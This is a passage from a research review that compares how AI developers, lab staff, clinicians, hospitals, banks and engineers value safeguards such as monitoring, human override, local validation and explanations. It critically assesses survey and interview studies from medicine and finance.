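| Giving people too much or misleading information | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Applying group statistics to individual patients | 68.4% | 80.4% |
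| Letting AI evaluate itself without outside oversight | 76.0% | 84.0% |

People in medicine agreed more than respondents overall with every statement, including the one about overregulation, so the last row may not mean that they put more weight on outside evaluation in particular. They were 8 percentage points above the overall figure on outside evaluation and 15 above it on overregulation. The overall figures include the medical respondents, so the true differences are larger. Full agreement among everyone else comes to roughly 71% on outside evaluation and 45% on overregulation.

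Medical respondents may therefore have agreed more often partly because they were readier to agree with any statement. All seven statements describe dangers, so anyone inclined to say yes will look worried about everything, and a few respondents complained that the wording was leading. Including some statements that AI is safe would have helped to separate real concern from this habit. A doctor may also sincerely want both independent tests of an AI system and fewer forms to fill in.

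Müller and colleagues also invited comments and received 1,004. Among the relevant comments on blind trust, 23% stressed rigorous clinical validation. Müller and colleagues treat these comments as unprompted, but by their own description the statement had mentioned insufficient validation. Their interpretation of the regulation results is even less convincing. People in countries with more developed AI sectors were more worried about overregulation, which they take as a sign that such countries want tighter regulation, although it suggests the opposite.

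The poll cannot cleanly separate clinicians from builders, because respondents could select several fields and selected about two on average. Medicine had 331 respondents, AI 431 and IT 360, and a doctor who also develops AI would count in both medicine and AI. Agreement was generally highest in medicine and management, and therefore lower in AI and IT. Müller and colleagues did not test whether the differences between professions were larger than chance would produce. They also did not adjust for age, although respondents over 40 tended to agree more.

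Someone who fully agrees that AI needs outside oversight could mean either a regulator's tests before release or a hospital's local validation.

### Staff of leading AI labs

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is the survey most directly about safeguards, and it gives little sign that builders neglect what happens after release. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to judge 50 practices on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 51 replied. The practices were for labs trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs.

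Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed more strongly with the 50 practices than the others did, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They call both differences statistically significant. This would reverse the pattern in Jakesch's ratings, but the result is doubtful for two reasons. Averaging the scores that the paper lists for each practice gives about 1.42 for lab staff and 1.39 for everyone else, which is almost the same. The significance test also treated every rating as if it came from a different person, although each respondent gave up to 50. This makes a result look more certain than it is.

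The scores for single practices are more useful here. Seven of them concern protection after release.

| Practice after release | Lab staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can use powerful models, and how | 1.92 | 1.73 |
| Keep testing released models for dangerous capabilities | 1.81 | 1.54 |
| Monitor released systems, their uses and their effects on society | 1.72 | 1.82 |
| Report accidents and near misses | 1.71 | 1.68 |
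| Have an emergency plan and practise it | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Treat major updates much like new models | 1.08 | 1.23 |

Lab staff gave higher scores than the other respondents to five of the seven items. None of the differences is statistically significant, but with at most 25 lab staff and 22 others, only a large difference could have been significant. Lab staff gave monitoring and incident reporting nearly the same scores as two of the best-known checks before release: audits by outside organisations (1.80) and attempts by outside testers to make a model misbehave (1.76).

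Other items on the list show larger differences. Lab staff gave less support to pausing training when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.36 against 1.91), registering large training runs with a government (0.87 against 1.32) and notifying a government before release (0.55 against 1.23). All three would restrict the labs or give outsiders more influence, as the theory of incentives and blame would predict. But lab staff gave more support to letting rival labs examine their models before release (1.22 against 0.25) and to publishing their own risk assessments (1.65 against 1.17), which could also hurt a lab. These differences weren't statistically significant either, so they are at most hints about motive.

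Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement, which Schuett and colleagues suspect is partly due to the abstract wording. It is hard to tell which practices respondents would give up, because there was so little disagreement and the survey did not ask them to choose between practices that compete for the same staff, such as testing and monitoring.

The lab staff were also an unusual group of builders. Schuett and colleagues picked people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, and 11 of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind. Their views in spring 2023 may differ from those of product engineers at the same companies, and are even weaker evidence of what people who develop sepsis alerts or credit models think.

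All 50 practices are duties for the lab. The emergency plan, for example, might include overriding a model's outputs, but the lab would do it. The survey had no questions about how much weight to give a hospital's local validation, a bank's power to reject a model's decision, or the time and training a nurse needs to question an alert. Surveys of clinicians, bank staff and programmers cover such controls more, but builders usually don't get the same questions.

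## Surveys of developers, clinicians, banks and programmers taken separately

Most surveys about AI at work question only one group. Developers answer questions about regulation or bias, clinicians about trust and alerts, and hospital managers about governance. Comparing the results cannot measure a gap between the groups, because any difference may come from the questions. For example, Nanyang Technological University's *Gap in AI regulation awareness among developers raises potential concerns* describes how researchers asked medical AI developers about the regulations they knew. The same researchers had earlier found that gastroenterologists generally trust and accept AI tools. These two studies don't show which group puts more weight on local validation.

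Single-group surveys are more useful for learning what people know and do. For example, whether a hospital monitors the AI it uses is better evidence of its priorities than whether its managers say monitoring is important.

### What medical AI developers know

Researchers have studied the views of clinicians, patients and health system leaders but know far less about how developers approach ethical problems, according to *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026). The NTU survey, one of the few to focus on developers, covered 122 of them from Singapore and other places, including China, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

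Of these developers, 57% knew of at least one regulatory framework for medical AI, such as the EU AI Act or Singapore's guidelines for AI in healthcare. The other 52 or so knew of none. Most of the developers' organisations (67%) had not adopted any framework.

This ignorance could weaken controls during deployment. Under the AI Act, a hospital will have to use the provider's instructions to monitor a high-risk system. A developer who doesn't know this may leave out information the hospital needs, such as which patients the model was never tested on.

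But the figures may make commercial builders look worse than they are. Developers outside universities knew of more frameworks than academics did, and senior developers knew of more than junior ones. Many academic models are never used on patients, so their developers have less need to know the rules. Developers whose organisations had adopted a framework were also more familiar with the rules, but adoption may not be the cause, since organisations that already employ well-informed developers may be more likely to adopt one.

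Most of the developers thought they should be responsible for the AI they create. They wanted guidance from a government or institutional ethics body, and they wanted to work with users and the organisations that supply the data. This is weak evidence against the idea that builders want to leave safety to others, because accepting responsibility in a survey doesn't commit a developer to anything, and a developer can feel responsible for a model's accuracy without feeling responsible for how a hospital ward uses it.

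Developers also have doubts about their own products. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias in Health Care*, a survey of 151 specialists in medical AI, 31% rated their own projects as fair, 34% as moderately fair, 12% as barely fair, and 1% as not fair at all. The certainty trough theory predicts such doubts among builders, but testing it would also require the views of the managers who buy the products.

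### What acute-care clinicians want

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025. They included doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and most worked in intensive care or emergency departments.

Forty-five of the 57 (79%) agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust in it, while 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that trust depends on transparency. But someone can believe that explanations help without having an opinion on how reliable AI is, and the median answer on reliability was neutral. Only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice, and 17 of those 22 were confident or moderately confident in its recommendations.

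Again, 45 of the 57 clinicians agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, and one intensive care physician feared that colleagues would treat its output as "golden" without knowing how the system was trained. This complicates the case for explanations, which benefit patients when they lead clinicians to trust a correct recommendation but add to automation bias when the recommendation is wrong and clinicians trust it anyway.

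The clinicians also trusted AI less with sicker patients. Three-quarters would trust it with a stable patient on a general ward, but 44% would with a critically ill patient in intensive care. Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals could introduce AI for less urgent cases first, and they want studies to test this.

Survey respondents also used a five-point scale, from "not important" to "essential", to rate how much six factors matter when a hospital introduces an AI system.

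| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Does not disrupt the workflow | 4.47 |
| Improves patient outcomes | 4.35 |
| Gives clear recommendations | 4.14 |
| Agrees with clinical judgement | 4.11 |
| Comes with training | 3.91 |
| Has an intuitive interface | 3.89 |

Clinicians rated training fifth, although the theory of work as imagined assumes that frontline users know how much it matters. Experience with AI may change this, since 12 of the 22 clinicians who had used it named insufficient training as a barrier, as many as named lack of trust. In interviews with 11 clinicians, several said hospitals introduced new systems with little explanation. They wanted hands-on help from trained colleagues rather than an online course.

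Clinicians rated fitting the workflow slightly higher than improving patient outcomes. The difference is too small to mean much in a sample of 57, but their ratings still reflect convenience as well as safety. The two may conflict, since a useful alert may have to interrupt someone.

All 57 survey respondents rated transparency as important or very important, but when the 11 interviewees compared mock alerts, 8 preferred one that did not mention AI. Some were tired of the term, and one nurse thought that seeing it on every alert could cause distrust. Clinicians may care more about why a recommendation makes sense than about what produced it. But a nurse who doesn't know that a recommendation comes from AI can't watch for the errors that AI tends to make.

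Ten of the 11 also preferred alerts that let them opt in to a recommendation over alerts that made them opt out, and interviewees wanted the power to override the system. The alerts were mock-ups, each pair differed in several ways at once, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. Several of the researchers also work on the clinical trial that supplied the alert design.

### Oversight in Kenyan newborn units

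The evidence from Kenya comes from staff who had used an AI system on real patients. AIFYA, a tablet-based system, uses a large language model to recommend care for newborns based on Kenya's national protocols. Its developers tested it on more than 500 newborns in public hospitals in Bungoma County between September 2024 and June 2025. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*.

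Fifty staff trained to use AIFYA, and 33 answered a survey at the end. None of the 33 had used AI in their work before. Twenty-six (79%) said human oversight was extremely or very important. Seventeen chose over-dependence on the technology as their main concern, and 10 chose the accuracy of its recommendations. However, 30 found AIFYA useful.

With only 33 respondents, the true share who rate oversight so highly could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 89%, even if the respondents were a random sample of such staff. AIFYA's training may also have influenced the answers, since the system requires clinicians to accept, change or reject every recommendation before they can continue.

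AIFYA makes errors that oversight could catch. Two specialists in newborn care reviewed its recommendations in 118 scenarios, with a third settling disagreements. They judged 75% correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. AIFYA logs every override, but the review did not cover whether staff had accepted the incorrect recommendations. The study therefore shows that oversight was needed and that staff valued it, but not whether it worked.

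AIFYA's builders also took deployment-side controls seriously. Besides requiring a human decision, they ran a two-day course with a test that users had to pass, linked each recommendation to the relevant page of the protocols, and trained staff to coach new colleagues. The team included a member from the Ministry of Health in Bungoma, and Kuria and colleagues say they designed the system with frontline clinicians. Commercial builders who sell to hundreds of hospitals may find it harder to provide such close support.

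### How many US hospitals monitor their AI

Even if frontline staff value oversight, their employers may neglect it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of hospital AI governance, reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024. The original survey does not support the implication that more than four in ten did no monitoring at all.

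The figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government report on the same survey, gives the full range of answers. The 58% are hospitals that evaluated or monitored *all or most* of their models after installation. The table covers hospitals that used predictive AI (models that estimate risks or sort patients into groups).

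| What hospitals checked, using local data | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after installation | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals did no checks after installation. Most hospitals monitored most of their models, a fifth monitored only some or a few, and nearly a fifth couldn't say. Conteh and colleagues add that most hospitals that monitored their models lacked continuous detection of drift, the decline in a model's performance as patients or practices change. None of the survey questions that Chang and colleagues list is about drift.

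The "don't know" answers are worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a clinical department may be doing it without telling them, or nobody may be doing it. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024, though changes in how people filled in the survey could explain part of the rise.

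Other features of the survey could make hospitals look more careful than they are. The question was about "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked each model once, a month after installing it, could truthfully answer "all models". Hospitals also reported on themselves, and only 51% replied, although the government adjusted the results for differences between hospitals that replied and those that didn't. The accuracy figures are higher than one would expect from Wong and colleagues' remark that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without internal validation. Both could be true if hospitals test their models only after staff start relying on them, because the survey had no question about when the tests took place.

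Chang and colleagues found that 62% of hospitals in a larger system monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The figure was 47% for critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, and 61% for other hospitals. A hospital group can employ a few specialists to check one model for all its members, while an independent hospital may have nobody with the right skills. Low rates of monitoring may therefore reflect a lack of staff rather than a belief that monitoring is unimportant.

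Deployers and builders also overlap among hospitals. Half of those that used predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, so some hospitals neglected to monitor models they had built.

When asked who was accountable for evaluating models, 66% of hospitals named a committee for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one group. The survey had no separate answer for nurses and doctors, though they may sit on the committees.

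These figures cover only predictive AI. By 2025 generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes, had become more common in US hospitals, as the title of *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* indicates. Generative AI is harder to monitor. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with whether the patient developed sepsis, but to check a generated note, someone has to read it and compare it with what happened in the consultation.

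Methods for monitoring are still developing. In November 2026 the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help it design a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals that buy them to agree on how they would spot a failure and who has the authority to switch a device off.

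### Financial firms and bought-in models

Chang and colleagues compare hospitals' shared responsibility for AI with the "three lines of defense" in finance, where frontline operations, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. This works only if the people doing the checks understand the model.

When a bank buys a model from an outside supplier, its risk manager can insist on tests and limit how staff use the model, but can't examine training data that the supplier keeps secret. The bank might therefore understand the model poorly because it neglected to ask questions, or because the supplier refused to answer them and so made the bank's controls on deployment harder to apply.

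A survey of bank managers could show who is responsible for each model, but only loan officers and fraud analysts could say whether they have the time and authority to reject its recommendations.

### Developers who build on other people's models

Software companies face a similar problem when they build products on models that someone else has trained. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers of such products for about an hour each, surveyed 86 practitioners, and compared developers' concerns with 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. They left out safety-critical products, which already have strict engineering rules.

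The developers were generally well aware of what could go wrong, including data leaks, biased output and deliberate misuse, but their practices did not match this awareness. Some monitored their systems, added technical safeguards or consulted experts, though some were much more thorough than others. Gao and colleagues judged these practices weakest at the beginning, when developers prepared a project and chose a model.

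Local validation should happen when a company chooses a model. For example, a company building a customer-service product on a downloaded language model should first test the model on its own customers' questions. But its developers, like programmers who use coding agents, are both builders and users, so inadequate testing at this stage doesn't show that builders neglect deployment-side controls while users value them.

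The developers blamed circumstances more than indifference. Their main complaint was a lack of guidance from policies and regulations, followed by poor documentation, missing benchmarks and inadequate monitoring methods. This complaint can be consistent with the NTU survey, in which many developers did not know about existing guidance. Gao and colleagues point out that existing frameworks are often too general for a developer to act on. A developer could, for example, read an entire framework and still not know how many test cases a new chatbot needs.

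People's stated awareness of a practice is therefore a poor guide to whether they follow it. The incident reports don't show which neglected practice matters most, because people report only the failures they notice and consider worth reporting. If a biased model ranks job applicants badly and nobody notices, the failure may never appear in the database.

### Programmers' trust in AI output

Surveys that ask programmers whether they trust AI output do not show which safeguards they favour. A programmer who expects errors and reviews every change may use AI more safely than one who trusts it without review. But a programmer can also report distrust and then accept code without reading it because a deadline is close. Records of how programmers approve coding agents' actions are better evidence of how carefully they check.

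## Interviews and joint design projects

A developer and a nurse may both say in a survey that explanations of AI output are essential, yet want different things from them. Interviewers can ask what each means. Researchers who follow a joint design project can also see the difference when the two have to agree on what to show on the screen. Such studies are small, however, and those on medical AI have typically included only four to six builders.

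### Designing a warning tool in Zurich

*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed a design project at University Hospital Zurich from October 2020 to December 2021. The hospital's neurological intensive care unit treats people with bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. Some of these patients later develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain gets too little blood. The project's tool estimated the risk of this happening within the next 48 hours.

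The developers trained the tool on the records of 143 patients, about half of whom had developed the complication. One model used facts known at admission, such as age and the severity of the bleed, and another used laboratory results that changed during the stay. The tool averaged the two models' scores. If one patient developed the complication and another did not, the tool gave the first a higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

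The researchers first surveyed 95 doctors and nurses. They then held a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and interviewed clinicians and developers about what an explanation should do. Finally, seven clinicians commented aloud on a prototype.

The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, so the prototype displayed *Shapley values*, which give each input's share of the difference between a prediction and the model's average. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players according to their contributions. Suppose a model's average risk score is 0.3. For one patient, age alone would raise the score to 0.4, severity alone would raise it to 0.5, and the two together raise it to 0.8. Age therefore adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, for an average of 0.2. Severity adds 0.2 if it comes first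 and 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.5, the difference between this patient's score and the average. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to compare, so software usually estimates the shares.

One senior physician thought the shares assigned to the admission facts were sensible but did not find the colour-coded display of changing laboratory results useful, saying "I am not a mathematician". The physician wanted to know what the team had done on the day the risk peaked, whether the patient had later developed the complication, and whether a drug that lowers pressure in the skull would reduce the risk.

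Bienefeld and colleagues identified three contrasts:

| | Developers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an explanation | To show how the model reached its result | To show whether the result makes clinical sense |
| Most trusted evidence | The data | The patient |
| Main use of machine learning | Discovering new patterns | Applying established medical knowledge |

The second contrast arose because the prototype could not examine patients. If a patient can no longer move an arm, a doctor may learn more from that than from the risk score, but the prototype had nowhere to enter it. The third arose when the prototype raised a patient's risk score because of a high white blood cell count. A junior doctor knew of no link between the cell count and the risk, and wondered whether the correlation was random.

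That doubt was reasonable, since a model trained on 143 patients can easily pick up chance patterns. But relying on established knowledge can delay a warning until the nurse can already see the problem, which removes much of its value. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a study in which sepsis alerts had to be held back until patients showed symptoms, because clinicians did not trust them earlier.

Redesigning the screen could not have helped the developers answer the physician's question about the drug, because the model had learned which measurements tend to accompany the complication, not what causes it. If a doctor entered a lower value for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, the score might fall even though the patient's risk had not changed. The developers would have needed a model of cause and effect to answer such questions.

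The Zurich developers put explanations on the clinicians' screen so that clinicians could check the tool, but the two groups disagreed about what checking requires. A doctor needs grounds for overriding the tool's score, and these clinicians looked for them in the patient's record and at the bedside. They had to consult the tool and the record separately because the hospital's record system did not allow full integration.

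Only four of the 112 reported participants were developers: a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers. The total adds 95 survey responses, six focus-group places and 11 interviews, so it may count some people twice. Interviews with four people working on one tool can show what developers and clinicians disagree about, but not how common the disagreement is. Because only clinicians thought aloud while testing the prototype, the study does not show whether developers from another project would have found the display any clearer.

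Other clinicians have responded more favorably to this sort of explanation. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians three types of explanation for a simple example. The clinicians tended to prefer Shapley scores, which show each input's importance, because they could read them at a glance. Some found the scores too simple to believe. Much of the difference from Zurich may be because a simple example in an interview is easier to read than a changing display for a critically ill patient. About half of the Dutch clinicians also wanted background on a model, such as its training data and how its builders had validated it, which would be evidence of builder-side safeguards.

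### Explanations that stay with engineers

In many organisations, explanations of a system's output never reach the people who use that output. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Machine learning engineers were the main users of explanations, and they used them to find faults in a model before release. Of the eight uses the paper lists, five were for engineers and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

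Engineers had practical reasons to keep explanations to themselves. Many explanations revealed faults that only an engineer could fix. One company's model for detecting raised cheeks, for example, relied on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. Other explanations took too long to calculate or could reveal private data. An insurer hoped to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the method kept selecting the same unusual drivers, who influenced everyone's premiums.

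Bhatt and colleagues use "end users" both for people who make decisions with a model and for people affected by those decisions. Their finding that explanations rarely reach end users therefore doesn't mean that loan officers never see them. In one of their case studies, data scientists at financial institutions train a credit model, and risk analysts review its Shapley values to check that it relies on the factors a person would. Loan officers have access to these values, but applicants do not see them. According to the paper, though, the values are generated after loan officers have vetted the model's outputs and decided whether to override them, so the explanation may come too late to help with that decision.

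About 20 of the people interviewed were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Several worried that the data would drift after deployment and wanted alerts when it did. These builders valued monitoring, at least of the model's inputs and predictions. Checking whether loan officers had stopped reading the model's recommendations would require separate monitoring.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a legal paper on credit scoring, still describes the output of explanation tools as aimed at developers and alien to people without machine learning experience. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability* (2026) cites earlier research in which even data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them.

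### Banks and fraud teams

In finance, a bank may also withhold explanations on purpose. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One bank used AI to mark mortgage applications with traffic-light colours. Office staff saw the colours, but the bank did not show them how the system worked in case they gamed it. An employee might, for example, adjust an application until the light turned green. But an employee who sees a red light without a reason has little basis for disputing it, so withholding explanations to prevent gaming can make it harder for staff to override the system.

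By contrast, a bank that used AI to detect money laundering showed its investigators which factors had contributed most to each warning. The interviewees considered investigators the most important audience for these explanations. However, the bank employees in the study were either developers of the systems or supervisors, such as risk officers and model owners, so their accounts of what investigators and mortgage staff need are second-hand.

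Kuiper and colleagues also listed ten types of information that could help explain an AI system, including its accuracy, its training data and who is accountable for it. The supervisors considered all ten relevant to their work in every case. The banks gave five sets of answers about what supervisors need, ranging from four types to all ten. Kuiper and colleagues conclude that banks take a narrower view, but two of the five sets matched the supervisors' answers completely or almost completely. The developers in particular associated explainability with technical tools such as Shapley values, while supervisors also wanted to know about the people and processes around the model.

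Dutch banks apply one demanding deployment-side control because regulation requires it. They must run a new model in the background for at least three years before using it to assess their own credit risk. Tufts Medicine followed the same principle when it silently tested the Epic sepsis model.

Developers and frontline staff may monitor the same system differently. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a model that automatically closes low-risk money-laundering alerts. Its developers built a display of performance and data drift, mainly for their own use. Such a display can reveal a change across thousands of alerts. Investigators and the people responsible for the risk separately checked the alerts that the model had closed, since an investigator can recognise when a particular alert should have stayed open.

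Fraud analysts had much in common with the Zurich clinicians. In interviews for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), they wanted explanations they could easily check against other data or their team's usual practice. They also said that managers often change an analyst's goals, and that the expected pace may differ between Black Friday and an ordinary day. An explanation that takes two minutes to check might be useful on an ordinary day but take too long on Black Friday.

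None of these finance studies compares the views of model developers, independent validators and loan officers on the same safeguards. They suggest what people in a bank might disagree about, but cannot show that developers care less than loan officers about override or monitoring.

### An infusion pump that adjusts itself

A study of intensive care comes closer to a direct comparison. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people between May and November 2019: 13 staff at an English hospital, five technology developers, four people involved in regulation or standards, and four patients who had been in intensive care.

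The interviews were about an imagined patient with diabetes and sepsis who receives insulin through a pump. Currently, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, starts the pump and adjusts the dose as the patient's blood sugar changes. An automated pump would check barcodes and start itself. An autonomous pump would also choose a treatment protocol and keep adjusting the dose within preset limits.

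Hospital staff wanted to be able to override the pump, and to get alerts and feedback so they knew what it was doing. They worried about losing skills they would need if it failed, such as calculating doses. They also feared being blamed for its mistakes.

One nurse doubted that the pump would save much time. Nurses check and adjust pumps while doing other things for a patient, so automation "would probably only free up seconds". The nurse adjusted the pump as part of assessing the patient, and could sometimes tell from a patient's appearance that things were about to go badly. The patient's relatives could also see that the nurse was doing something. A developer who treats dose adjustment as a separate chore could remove a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Hollnagel describes this kind of gap between imagined and actual work. Nurses might still make these observations without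 a pump to adjust, but the hospital would have to set aside time for them.

Developers put more stress on assurance, the evidence and independent checks behind a claim that a device is safe. One argued that AI needed the same robust design process, standard of evidence and independent oversight as other medical devices. Another wanted hospital data to improve the system, and wanted to know when it had gone wrong. But developers and hospitals would first have to agree on who owned the data and who paid for collecting it. Participants said that manufacturers have only sporadic contact with users, often after a problem.

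The developers' priorities therefore included deployment-side controls such as incident reporting and post-deployment monitoring, which would give them the data they wanted. One developer also recognised that staff would need a different kind of training, because supervising an autonomous pump would be more like monitoring a nuclear power plant than operating a device. Bainbridge's work on control rooms suggests that this kind of monitoring would be difficult.

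Staff raised problems that only a builder could solve. One educator at the hospital listed steroids, adrenaline, feeding and the fluids used to dilute other drugs as things that could alter a patient's blood sugar. The pump's training data would have to cover combinations of these. The same educator asked whether the pump should keep raising the dose or call for help if the usual maximum dose of insulin had no effect. Staff and developers could agree that the pump needs alerts but still disagree about when it should sound one.

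The groups agreed on many other points. People in all of them thought AI could reduce errors, and participants widely agreed that staff would need education about it. Nobody disputed the value of existing safety practices. One developer shared the staff's fear about blame and recognised the risk of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, expecting clinicians to bear responsibility almost by default unless they could prove otherwise.

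All the groups discussed the same patient and pump, which makes their answers easier to compare than answers from separate surveys. But Sujan and colleagues don't report how many people in each group raised each point. Developers may have supported override without mentioning it or being quoted on it. Three of the five developers worked on medical devices, so they were probably more familiar with device standards than people new to healthcare would be. Two of the researchers, Sujan and Habli, later argued that hospitals should judge the safety of an AI system's use rather than of its software alone, so the interviews are not independent support for that argument.

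### Who answers for a mistake

One nurse whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed imagined a patient dying because a pump had stopped delivering a drug without warning anyone. The nurse thought explaining this to a coroner might not be enough, because "It's my pin number, it's still my patient". A British nurse's PIN is a professional registration number, so the nurse worried about being held personally responsible for the pump's failure.

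In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) asked 40 staff at one National Health Service trust in the West Midlands about accountability. They classify 28 participants as clinicians, six as AI developers and six as administrators. Twenty-eight of the 40 participants thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share some of the responsibility. At least 11 people held both views, since the two counts add up to 51.

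The paper does not break these answers down by profession, but even if all 12 developers and administrators placed primary responsibility on clinicians, at least 16 of the 28 clinicians must have done so too. This counts against the idea that clinicians generally want to pass responsibility to builders. It is not conclusive, because another passage gives the number of clinicians as 20, which would reduce the minimum to eight.

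The trust's developers saw oversight as partly their job. One described building a feedback loop for clinicians to question or confirm the AI's suggestions. Another asked whether giving a patient the wrong priority would count as a user error or a fault in the algorithm, and wanted an agreed procedure for reporting such cases. An administrator said that the trust logged each recommendation and whether staff followed or overrode it. But clinicians were concerned that these logs were not part of the trust's process for investigating serious incidents, which would make the logs of little use in preventing another accident.

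For *Exploring the social dimensions of AI integration in healthcare*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2025) interviewed 38 people in Tübingen, Germany, including nine clinicians and six AI experts. The clinicians proposed moving responsibility for AI errors from users to manufacturers, while the AI experts wanted liability laws settled in advance. The British and German answers can be consistent, since a doctor may accept responsibility for a patient's care and still think the manufacturer should pay when its software is wrong.

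Of the five groups in Tübingen, only the AI experts did not mention AI's effect on medical decisions or on relations between doctors and patients. Builders may overlook these effects, but six interviews are weak evidence of that. Even if a fifth of all AI experts would raise a given concern, about a quarter of random groups of six would include no one who did. The experts had given some thought to life at work, since they warned that forcing people to adapt to technical solutions often led to frustration.

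### Where engineers' responsibility ends

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) report on interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually placed the responsibility for preventing it outside their own team. An engineer may therefore take a harm seriously and still do nothing about it.

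Widder and Nafus trace part of this to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it can also encourage engineers to think of the people who use their software as outside the part they are responsible for.

A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models thought it could do no more harm than any other machine learning. An engineer further along the development chain had built a translation system from existing components to demonstrate its speed and accuracy. The engineer did not take full responsibility for the components, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought that "final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality software to defence clients worked much closer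 to the users, but was glad that programme managers acted as a buffer between them.

There is a reasonable case for dividing responsibility this way, because someone who publishes a translation component cannot foresee every use of it, and a hospital that wants to translate discharge instructions is better placed to test the component on them. But the division protects patients only if the hospital knows that testing is its job and has the information to do it. Gao and colleagues interviewed developers who build products on other people's models, and these developers complained of poor documentation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the possible result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each organisation in the chain can plausibly blame another.

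Engineers with this outlook may still value deployment-side controls highly. The translation engineer could believe that the client's checks matter more than anything done earlier, and so think the responsibility belongs with the client. A survey would record strong support for local validation, even though the client might receive no help carrying it out.

The division of work can also hide problems from builders. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how it gathered data, and so could not recognise limitations in the dataset that a radiographer might have spotted quickly. At another company, engineers often completed the ethics assessments, although a user researcher who talked to customers thought user researchers might do them better.

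Widder and Nafus selected these examples to explain how engineers think, and they seldom report how many of the 27 held a particular view. Their sample also covers many kinds of product, from translation to military training, so it doesn't show whether people who build sepsis alerts, who may work with hospitals for months, draw the same boundary.

Some engineers did look beyond their own part of the work when they saw the people affected. One team building a body scanner tested it on themselves and shared their reactions to seeing their own bodies measured. On another project, an engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but the engineer realised the system would report workers as idle when they took a break. The engineer's team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew.

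This kind of contact is harder to keep up as a product spreads. One participant, who did user research for a machine learning framework, knew all of its clients and was confident that none of them used it for harm. After the framework's public release there might be 10,000 clients, and the participant did not expect to be able to track how they used it.

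## Fieldwork where AI systems are put to use

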